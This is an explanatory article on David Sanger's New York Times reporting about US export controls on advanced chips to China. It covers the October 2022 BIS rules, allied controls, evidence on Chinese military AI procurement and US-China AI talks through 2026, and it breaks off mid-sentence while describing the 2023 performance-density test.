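# David E. Sanger's reporting on US chip export controls against China

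## October 2022: the chip rules and Sanger's part in covering them

David E. Sanger is an American journalist who covers the White House and national security for The New York Times. Since autumn 2022 he has also covered the US effort to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The US does this through export controls, which are laws or rules that forbid selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. On 7 October 2022 BIS announced broad restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (the October 2022 rules), which two administrations have since revised.

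Sanger joined the Times in 1982, after Harvard. He spent six years in Tokyo, first writing about business and technology and later running the bureau, while Japan's bubble economy grew and collapsed. In the mid-1990s he moved to Washington as chief economic correspondent there, and in 1999 he began covering the White House. He had reported on exports to China well before 2022, as part of a Times team that won a Pulitzer Prize for covering the Clinton administration's struggle to control them. His books include *Confront and Conceal* (2012), on Barack Obama's covert wars; *The Perfect Weapon* (2018), on cyber conflict; and *New Cold Wars* (2024), on American rivalry with China and Russia.

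### Who reported the rules

Reporters other than Sanger wrote the Times's first news articles on the October 2022 rules. Ana Swanson wrote the report of 7 October, *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* (2022). Experts told her that the rules appeared to be the broadest export controls in a decade. She compared them with the Trump administration's campaign, which mainly targeted the telecoms company Huawei. The new rules affected dozens of Chinese firms and also targeted China's still-developing ability to make its own advanced chips. An official had told reporters the day before that the government would refuse most licences.

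Swanson and Edward Wong followed on 13 October with an account of how the policy came about, *With New Crackdown, Biden Wages Global Campaign on Chinese Technology* (2022). The NZ Herald reprinted it under both their names. Julian Barnes and David McCabe contributed reporting. The article draws on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and industry executives, most of whom spoke anonymously.

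By their account, the argument inside the administration had run for about a year. In October 2021, US intelligence agencies began warning companies and officials about Chinese progress in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and semiconductors. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and others then pushed to curb sales of chip technology. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, and her deputies wanted to win over allied governments first. They argued that if the United States acted alone, American companies would lose business and Chinese firms would buy much the same technology from foreign competitors.

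Meanwhile the existing tool, the Entity List, was failing. The list names foreign organisations to which exporters may not sell sensitive products without a licence, and Donald Trump's administration had added hundreds of companies to it. But each entry named a particular company at a particular address, and Ivan Kanapathy, a former China director at the National Security Council, told Swanson and Wong that firms could get round the list fairly easily. Officials suspected Huawei and the Chinese military of trying to buy through front companies. They also thought that industry lobbying had weakened the restrictions on SMIC, mainland China's leading manufacturer of chips designed by other firms.

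In March 2022 Sullivan joined a call with the heads of three American equipment makers, KLA, Applied Materials and Lam Research. One executive recalled him saying that the United States wanted to freeze Chinese technology, and that any limits on equipment would come jointly with allies. The United States imposed the limits in October without public measures from any ally. The National Security Council replied that it had kept to its message, because it had restricted only tools that American companies make and no foreign company can match. Specialists from four departments had spent months going through spreadsheets to identify these tools. Restricting only these tools partly answers Raimondo's objection, at least until a foreign company catches up.

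Two events in the summer of 2022 hastened the October rules. In July, a report that SMIC had produced a chip to rival some of the complex ones made in Taiwan angered the White House and Congress. In August, the administration sent letters to equipment manufacturers and chip companies barring certain sales. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls* that the chip designers Nvidia and AMD were among the recipients. The October rules turned the restrictions in letters to individual companies into a regulation that applied to everyone.

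In the week after the announcement, Sanger himself covered Joe Biden's National Security Strategy, the White House's formal statement of threats and priorities. AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and electronics, quoted the passage that lists export controls, investment screening and counterintelligence among the administration's means of protecting American technology. Sullivan presented the strategy in a speech on 12 October and used the phrase "small yard, high fence", the administration's term for placing strict restrictions on a small number of technologies.

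### What the rules restrict

The October 2022 rules restrict chips, equipment and supplies for chip factories, and the work of American citizens and companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited military and surveillance uses of computing as its reasons. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), published by the bureau, contains the full text.

The part that has drawn most attention since concerns AI chips, processors built to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. A chip falls under the new entry if it passes two tests together. It must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. It must also reach a score of 4,800 on a measure of calculating power:

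trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation ≥ 4,800

The 2022 text gives only the formula for this product, which BIS has since named total processing performance. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length gives a chip roughly the same score in either format. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

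Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for AI work at the time, illustrates the test. It performs about 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 624 × 8 = 4,992. At 16 bits it performs about 312 trillion, and 312 × 16 is also 4,992. Nvidia advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but BIS counts only dense ones. The A100's link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes a second. The chip therefore exceeds one limit by 4 per cent and meets the other exactly, so it is hard to believe that BIS set the limits without this product in mind.

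The entry covers a chip only if it meets both tests, so fast calculation alone is not enough. A manufacturer could easily avoid the entry by leaving the processor as it was and slowing the link to below 600 gigabytes a second. The limit on the link was aimed more at big clusters than at single processors, because training a large model takes many chips working at once and constantly exchanging results.

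For factories the rules work in two ways. BIS listed certain machines that now need a licence for China whoever the buyer is. The descriptions are very narrow. One covers equipment that lays down metal a layer of atoms at a time and can fill, without leaving gaps, a hole less than 40 nanometres across and more than five times as deep as it is wide. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)

The other way is much wider. Any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, needs a licence if the seller knows that it will help to develop or make chips at a Chinese factory working above a certain level. The agency's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives the levels:

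- Logic chips, which do the calculating: 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with non-planar transistors. In these the switch stands up from the silicon instead of lying flat in it, which lets engineers make it smaller without losing control of the current.
- DRAM, a computer's working memory: a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between one repeated feature of the pattern and the next.
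- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off: 128 layers or more. Makers of this memory gain capacity by stacking cells upwards.

The rules are difficult for a factory that makes both old and new kinds of chip, because the licence requirement depends on what the plant produces as well as what the seller ships. For some goods, the seller needs a licence even if it cannot find out what the factory makes. BIS applied similar restrictions to parts and materials for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

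The controls would have had little effect if they had covered only goods exported from the United States. Nvidia designs the A100 in California, but TSMC, Taiwan's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures it. BIS dealt with this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Under the version for advanced chips, a foreign-made chip is subject to US law if it is the direct product of specified US software or technology, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule applies only if the seller also knows that the chip, or a product containing it, is going to China. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools or design software, so the origin condition excludes very few advanced chips.

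The rules also restricted some exports from China. Chinese companies design advanced chips and send the designs abroad for manufacture. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export this design technology from China to anywhere in the world if a company headquartered in China had developed it using certain US-controlled software. BIS told foreign recipients to consider checking that the licence existed. A Chinese design firm therefore could not simply have TSMC make substitutes for the Nvidia chips it could no longer buy.

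BIS wrote another version of the foreign direct product rule for supercomputers, which it defined by their computing power within a given volume. A stricter version covers 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts depend on US technology but are made outside the US, so ordinary controls would do little to limit the American contribution.

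The last part of the rules bars "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and companies) from supporting the development or production of chips above the thresholds at factories in China without a licence. Support includes shipping goods, arranging for others to ship them, and servicing machines, even if the goods have no American content. An American engineer, for example, needs a licence to maintain a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese factory. Earlier controls of this type generally applied only if the person knew of a forbidden use, such as a missile programme. BIS dropped that condition for advanced chipmaking, arguing that outsiders could no longer identify such uses because China had deliberately merged its civilian and military industries.

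Applicants could expect BIS to refuse a licence in most cases. The main exception was for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain allied countries, which BIS promised to judge case by case. Swanson and Wong reported that companies stopped shipments at once and that Intel, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix obtained temporary exemptions. The equipment controls began on 7 October, the limits on US persons on 12 October and those on AI chips on 21 October. A temporary general licence, valid to 7 April 2023, let many foreign companies keep assembling and testing restricted chips in China for customers elsewhere. BIS expected the rules to add only about 1,700 licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the related software and know-how.

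### Sanger's first reaction

Sanger gave his opinion of the rules on *GZERO World*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer's public television programme. When Bremmer asked how surprised he was that the United States had adopted such a policy, Sanger said he was surprised only that it had taken so long. PBS's *Is America Safe?* (2022) is the 4 November broadcast, and GZERO Media's *America at risk* is a transcript of the longer podcast version.

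Sanger began his explanation by saying that China had advanced quickly in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and the biosciences but still could not make the smallest chips, those "narrower than seven nanometers". Making them depends on machines from a single Dutch company. He meant ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, used to print circuit patterns on silicon. Sanger said Washington was "going out of its way" to keep these machines from China.

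That is a fair description of the American campaign, but it does not fit the October 2022 rules very well. Swanson and Wong had written three weeks earlier that the measures placed no direct restriction on foreign equipment makers, and the National Security Council said it had limited itself to tools without foreign competition. Keeping Dutch machines out of China depended on negotiations with the Dutch government. When discussing the rules in the interview, Sanger also spoke only about China's ability to manufacture chips. He did not mention the limit on selling finished AI chips, which has since become the centre of the dispute.

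In the podcast, Sanger was blunter about why the United States had waited than in the broadcast, which omits the passage. American companies had invented the leading chips and then let manufacturing move abroad, assuming that global supply chains would hold. Sanger blamed the industry, then George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. He said Biden had "actually paid attention to the alarm", while the Trump administration recognised and talked about the problem but "didn't do much". This is a little harsh on the Trump administration. Swanson and Wong credit it with opening talks with Japan and the Netherlands about chipmaking equipment and imposing the first restrictions on SMIC, though Biden's officials considered those restrictions too weak.

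Sanger called the rules "fingers in the dike", an attempt to delay China for years more, though he expected it to work the technology out eventually. This is an early form of the argument that controls need only buy time for something else to be done. For Sanger in November 2022, that meant building factories in the United States. He told Bremmer that delay "only works" if that happens, and he thought it was happening too slowly. The plants that TSMC and Samsung were building in the American Southwest, he said, would deal with less than 5 per cent of the problem once they opened. He gave no source for the figure, and "the problem" is vague, but from the context he seems to have meant American dependence on Taiwan for the most advanced chips.

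He also asked whether the policy itself could be dangerous. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was set on containing their country's technological power, they might respond in other fields, including the military one. He immediately connected this possibility with Taiwan, but left the question open.

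## 2023: the rules explained as a way to slow China's military AI

In November 2022 Sanger thought that delaying China would help only if the United States built chip factories in the meantime. Six months later he described another use for the delay in *The Next Fear on A.I.: Hollywood's Killer Robots Become the Military's Tools*, a Times analysis published on 5 May 2023. Sanger (2023) wrote that Biden had presented the October 2022 rules partly as a chance for American industry to become competitive again, but that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had "a second agenda: arms control".

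Sanger explains the reasoning in a few lines. China's military needs advanced chips to develop AI-driven weapons, so denying it the chips delays the weapons. The delay gives the White House and other governments time to work out rules for the use of AI in sensors, missiles and cyberweapons.

In this argument, arms control can mean either limiting an opponent's weapons by denying it chips or negotiating limits that both governments accept. In Sanger's account, the chip controls are meant to make such an agreement possible, and much of the later disagreement is about whether they can.

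### Whom Sanger quoted

The article appeared the day after Biden dropped in on a White House meeting of technology executives and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". His national security aides told Sanger that the remark reflected recent classified briefings on how AI might affect war, cyber conflict and, in the most extreme case, decisions about using nuclear weapons.

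In the shorter version sent to other newspapers, Sanger quotes three people besides Biden. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, opposed a proposed six-month pause in developing the successors to ChatGPT because foreign adversaries would not stop. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, said that companies were talking informally about safety rules. He also saw an unsolved military problem in attacks that come too fast for a human to decide on a response, because the response has to be automatic and the warning may be false. Tom Burt of Microsoft thought AI would help the defenders of computer networks more than the attackers, though Sanger added that other experts disagreed. According to a summary by Alejandro Martínez, the Spanish edition, *El nuevo temor relacionado con la IA* (2023), also includes the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who wanted an off switch on any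 autonomous weapon, and an estimate of at least 13 nuclear near misses between 1962 and 2002.

Sherman, Schmidt and Burt do not discuss the chip rules. Sanger introduces the "second agenda" with "the theory goes" but does not say whose theory it is, so readers cannot tell whether it came from the officials who designed the rules or from others who explained them afterwards. He also does not quote anyone who disputes it.

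Sanger wrote that nobody knew what kind of arms control, "if any, might work", and that the new chatbots had made the chip limits look like "just a temporary fix". Some experts told him that limiting chips was still the best hope, since nobody could stop the software from spreading. Sanger expected many such plans in the next few years, at a time when the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to negotiate even over old weapons. He returned to the subject that July, when he moderated a panel called *New Technologies and Old Treaties* at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual conference on national security. He first asked the former defence secretary Mark Esper about China's nuclear build-up and its lack of interest in joining New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons.

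### What officials said in public

BIS openly gave a military purpose for the rules when it announced them in October 2022. It said that China was using advanced computing to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make military decisions faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous military systems. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. BIS did not give American competitiveness as a reason, so if the rules had two agendas, the military one came first, at least on paper.

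Help for industry came mainly through a separate law, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, distinguishes the act from the export controls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. Sanger's opening contrast seems to conflate the two, much as he did in his interview with Bremmer.

Jake Sullivan had described the aim of the controls on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rules came out. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, but that this was no longer enough for advanced chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The "high fence" in his speech on 12 October fits this aim.

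Sanger's account goes beyond this record by describing the controls as a way to buy time for governments to agree on rules. That policy would end once they agreed, and China might reasonably ask for access to the chips again as part of the deal. Keeping the largest possible lead, by contrast, has no natural end and needs no agreement with China. Officials could have held both aims in 2022, but they would eventually have had to choose between them.

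American diplomacy at the time also aimed for less than the phrase "arms control" suggests. A month before Sanger's article, *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023) described the United States, Britain and many of their allies as favouring voluntary codes of conduct for military AI. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, had outlined an American proposal of this kind in February. Any rules that the delay was meant to make possible would therefore probably have been voluntary.

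Former officials have confirmed part of Sanger's account. Buchanan says he and others joined the administration already convinced that computing power was important, and spent 2021 and 2022 getting the controls into place, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This supports Sanger's claim that AI was central to the controls. His claim that officials wanted the delay in order to negotiate still seems to rest on his unnamed sources.

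### Does China's military need American chips?

Much of the public evidence comes from the Chinese military's purchasing notices, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) began studying before the rules existed. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The number of chips is tiny, but the contracts show that the buyers preferred American designs when they had a free choice.

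CSET also concluded that controls aimed only at military buyers would probably fail. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, bought chips through intermediaries and bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that used American chips. This is a good argument for restricting the whole country, as the October 2022 rules did.

The larger Georgetown study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers the first two years after the rules. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from January 2023 to December 2024, in which the PLA invites companies to bid for work. The researchers picked these out of a bigger collection with keyword searches and a language model. They also used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves, checking it against the Chinese text.

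One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to find American ships and submarines, to make and detect deepfakes, and to advise commanders. The PLA values the advisory software partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. Most requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months. Some called for Nvidia or AMD chips, or for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained them on American hardware.

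Probasco and her colleagues acknowledge that their collection contains no classified documents, that they did not count requests by type of technology, and that they cannot tell whether the PLA ever received or used a working product. Their study is strong evidence of what the PLA wants but much weaker evidence of what it has. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings, because the notices are no longer online and the study does not cite individual ones.

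In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, two of the researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, have since reported hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the rules forbid, to model radar and infrared signatures using DeepSeek and Alibaba language models. In July 2024 another unit wanted to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia's V100 or A100. But many other requests required Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how much the PLA uses American chips overall.

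WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, covered a longer period. Its analyst John Costello examined more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. He found more than 500 requests for Nvidia chips by military units, in nearly every branch of the armed forces, Ana Swanson and Tripp Mickle reported for the Times in *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). One cyber unit wanted four servers with A100 chips that could run a password-cracking program. Nearly half of the requests for specific models were for the A100 or the A800, a version with a slower link to other chips, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

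These totals do not measure evasion, because they include years when the chips were still legal to sell. The records also show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but not whether they did. Reuters separately reviewed papers, patents and tenders, and could not determine whether the Nvidia chips in use came from stocks bought before the rules. That explanation is less likely for more recent purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million in total or $30,000 each, that Chinese universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, believes that the institutions' academic status helped hide their ties to the military and intelligence services.

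Nvidia replies that such numbers are too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told Swanson and Mickle that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that China has more than enough chips of its own for military purposes. The comparison is only partly fair, because training a leading model or serving millions of customers takes tens of thousands of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. The DeepSeek model that the laboratory named in its request for sixteen H100s has about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes. One H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so two can store the model.

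The small purchases therefore matter mainly because they show that civilian companies do the expensive training and the PLA adopts the finished models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that limits on computing power affect the PLA mainly by slowing those companies. If they are right, the rules can delay China's military AI only as much as they delay Chinese AI in general.

### How much the rules delay

Costello did find signs of delay. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the PLA's cyber force, had more trouble obtaining chips after the 2022 and 2023 controls. Some of its tenders failed, and it had to reissue them in another form. Other buyers lowered their technical requirements. Costello told the Times that the controls introduce "a lot of friction", but he estimated that the military needed only about a year to adapt, by buying through shell companies and other new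 intermediaries. His *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) traces a network of 374 companies and describes American chips hidden inside supposedly Chinese servers.

A year or so of difficulty for some buyers is worth something, but it is a short time in which to negotiate a treaty.

Many weapons would not be delayed even if export controls blocked every advanced chip. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, supports strict controls but concedes that several military uses of AI do not necessarily require advanced chips. His main example is computer vision, the software that recognises objects in images. A drone that finds its own target may need little more than this. He thinks advanced chips matter more for combining data from many sensors, running and training language models, and building systems that advise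 commanders.

An example in Sanger's own article also supports this. Patriot air-defence missiles, he wrote, have long had an automatic mode that fires them without human intervention when targets arrive too fast for the crew. Engineers built that mode decades before the A100. So the rules could plausibly slow the development of software that advises generals, but would do much less to slow the "autonomous killer robots" in Sanger's opening.

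Bresnick also calls the controls a delaying tactic. He argues that the delay "buys the Pentagon time" to harden American forces against Chinese surveillance and to adopt AI faster. This is closer to Sullivan's aim of keeping a lead than to Sanger's focus on arms control.

### The case against negotiating

Others think an agreement would do harm. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, accept most of the theory that Sanger described but reject its last step, trading the advantage for a treaty. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four chip companies. They want strict controls on everything China needs for AI, including hardware, software, rented computing and skilled people.

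They have two main reasons. One is that China would cheat. American courts and agencies would hold American companies to an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese ones ignored it. Since China is behind, it would gain from slowing everyone else down. The other is that nobody could verify the agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal document in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing visible to inspect. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the paper in which this argument appears, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.)

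Verification is difficult. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also found several characteristics of AI that make it hard to control, though they proposed steps that would improve the chances of later agreements. But Dodge and Hochberg's favourite historical case does not illustrate the verification problem well. They point out that other countries knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Better inspection would not have helped, because those countries lacked the will to act.

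Their own policy also depends on a lot of monitoring. They want the United States to control even "the chips already in the wild", which would require knowing roughly where those chips are. If governments can track chips well enough to deny access to them, they may be able to count them well enough to support an agreed limit. Such a limit would not determine what China does with its chips, and the objection about cheating would remain.

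### The talks that followed

American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, nineteen months after the rules. The meeting achieved little. The United States sent senior security officials and technical experts. China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the chip controls, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *MAD problem*. This is awkward for Sanger's theory that the controls would make time for negotiation, because they had become a reason for China not to negotiate.

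The refusal did not last, at least on one subject. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported that Paul Dean of the State Department had invited China and Russia earlier that month to declare that humans would always control the use of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, while the export controls were still in force, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

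The pledge covers only the decision to fire, not the systems that warn of an attack or advise on a response, where Schmidt's false signal would cause harm. Neither government has to prove that it is complying. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan still values the exchange with China as "a breaking of the seal". He says that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that the team was not particularly interested.

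Little happened for the next year and a half. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted the following May that no further discussions had taken place. By then both governments were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit that month, and officials planned a first round of talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

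So the alarm over a new American model did more to restart the talks than any time gained by withholding chips. The controls may still have helped indirectly, if they widened an American lead that China wanted to negotiate away. By August 2026, some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of arms control, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said in the article that the Chinese "realize there is a gap in capability", and that they appeared more interested in talking about AI than about nuclear weapons or missile defence. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *MAD problem*, says instead that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. The Geneva meeting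 fits Zhao's view, but the events of 2026 fit Medeiros's, so the effect of an American lead on China's willingness to negotiate is quite uncertain.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the agreement is not arms control, since it restrains neither side and includes no way to enforce or verify it. She compares it with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that rivals took to avoid starting a war by accident. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, had recommended similarly modest talks, with export controls off the agenda. Probasco and her colleagues also favour talks but think binding commitments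 are unlikely.

Sanger's pessimism in 2023 about nuclear arms control has held up well, since New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. He was perhaps too gloomy about AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) credits cooperation on AI with modest progress in reducing nuclear risks, outside traditional arms control.

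The latest step came when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said at one point that the agreement applied to "any military decisions" and at another that it applied only to major operations. The difference is large, since most uses of AI in war, such as choosing a single target, fit the first description but not the second. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

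## 2023 and 2024: allies, tighter rules and Sanger's verdict

In November 2022, Sanger said that Washington was working to keep Dutch lithography machines out of China. The new American rules did not yet block those machines. The foreign direct product rule covered foreign chips but not the foreign machinery used to make them, as Swanson explained in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (2023). The Biden administration therefore had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own companies.

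### The Dutch and Japanese controls

In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen and Emily Benson give two reasons why the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan. The first was that the two countries could undo the October 2022 rules. BIS had restricted 11 types of machine that only American companies made. Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of these markets because competing would have cost them billions for a small share of sales. With the Americans gone, they might have had China to themselves. Allen and Benson thought China would need decades to replace the machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

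Emily Kilcrease of CNAS gave a similar warning ten days before the deal, in Rogers and Swanson's *Netherlands Considers Sending Patriot Missile System to Ukraine* (2023). She compared the rules' immediate effect to "punching a hole into every chip fab in China" that met the specifications, but said that over time companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron would have a strong incentive to develop alternatives to American tools.

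The second reason was that Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, so the United States had few of its own to withhold.

The three governments reached agreement in Washington on Friday 27 January 2023. Swanson alone wrote the Times report, citing people familiar with the talks. None of the governments announced the deal, and she could give few details of its terms beyond some limits on deep ultraviolet lithography machines. These print with a longer wavelength of light than ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and which the Dutch had refused to license for China since 2019. The most advanced deep ultraviolet machines, called immersion machines, shine the light through water to print finer patterns.

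Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because they had not settled all the details. Silence also gave China less to retaliate against. The two allies still had to write their own regulations. The usual forum for agreeing such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, needs the consent of every member, including Russia.

Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023. They require a licence for 23 types of chipmaking technology but do not single out China, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. The Dutch published theirs in June, to take effect in September. They covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error in lining up one printed layer with the one beneath, so a lower figure means a more precise machine.

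That limit left out the 1980Di, an ASML immersion machine that can still help make fairly advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS raised the limit in its own rules to 2.4 nanometres, which covers the 1980Di. BIS also lowered the share of American content that brings a foreign lithography machine under US law, from 25 per cent to anything above zero. Fuller (2023), a specialist on China's chip industry at Copenhagen Business School, calls this "the ugly unilateral side" of the allied controls. Nine months after the understanding, the United States had claimed a veto over some Dutch exports that the Netherlands allowed.

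Chinese factories used the months between the agreement and the regulations to stockpile Dutch and Japanese machines, and imports surged in the third quarter of 2023.

Sanger later described the diplomacy in Audible's *Is America Headed into a New Cold War?*, a podcast by the journalist Peter Bergen. He spoke of "pretty secret negotiations" over ASML between Biden and Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister. He thought the relationship they built was partly why Rutte was about to become head of NATO.

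### The chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

Huawei cast doubt on the controls in late August 2023, when it began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone while Raimondo was visiting Beijing. SMIC had made the phone's processor in Shanghai with a 7-nanometre process, much more advanced than the 16 or 14 nanometres at which the American restrictions on factories begin. Raimondo called it "disturbing".

Fuller blames the way BIS handled licences. The written rules were strict, but a source close to American equipment makers told him the agency had approved licences widely, with little regard for its own technical standards. SMIC also ordered machines for its older factories, though only the advanced Shanghai plant could plausibly use them. Other companies, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, ordered spare parts. One of these companies was next to an SMIC factory in Beijing.

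Much of this rests on anonymous sources, but the sales figures are consistent with it. Sales to China by Applied Materials and Lam Research fell after the October 2022 rules, then jumped in the third quarter of 2023. Fuller also notes that BIS was much stricter with YMTC, a Chinese memory maker it had added to the Entity List in December 2022. The same rules had quite different results depending on how officials applied them.

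Fuller goes a little far in calling the phone's chip "a direct result of loose licensing". SMIC had already produced an advanced chip by July 2022, before the rules existed. Loose licensing probably does more to explain how SMIC made enough advanced chips for a popular phone than how it learned to make them.

He was not very hopeful about the October 2023 revision either. The revision narrowed the descriptions of restricted machines other than those for lithography, partly to match Japan's wording. A machine "designed for" advanced chips needed a licence, but one merely capable of making them might not. One industry source called the result a "hot mess".

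### Limits on investment

Sanger and Peter Baker reported for the Times on one of the main measures of that summer, the executive order that Biden signed on 9 August 2023. The opening of their article appears in AllSides' *Biden Orders Ban on U.S. Investments in China's Sensitive High-Tech Industries* (2023). They wrote that the order would stop American venture capital and private equity firms from funding Chinese work on semiconductors, quantum computers and certain uses of AI.

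According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *President Biden Has Banned Some U.S. Investment in China*, the order prohibited some deals outright, especially those with military or surveillance uses, and required investors only to notify the government of less sensitive ones. It had no immediate effect because the Treasury still had to write the regulations. But it extended the policy to investment, which export controls do not cover, so a Chinese company could no longer count on American money to develop its own version of a forbidden product.

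### The A800 and the H20

Nvidia had found a way round the limit on AI chips within weeks. Its A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, so it needed no licence. Chinese server makers were soon offering it. The analyst Wayne Lam told Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that it looked like "a repackaged A100".

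On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was dropping link speed as a test of whether a chip was restricted. *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, calls this measure "interconnect bandwidth". BIS explained that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. Without the link test, the A800, which scores the same as the A100, was over the limit of 4,800. The change took effect on 17 November, about a year after the A800 went on sale.

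BIS also added a test of performance density:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Without this test, a customer could have bought many small chips and combined them. Suppose Nvidia divided a chip that scores 6,400 into four, each scoring 1,600. Each would be far below 4,800, but would do as much calculation per square millimetre as the original. For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 rule has two levels:

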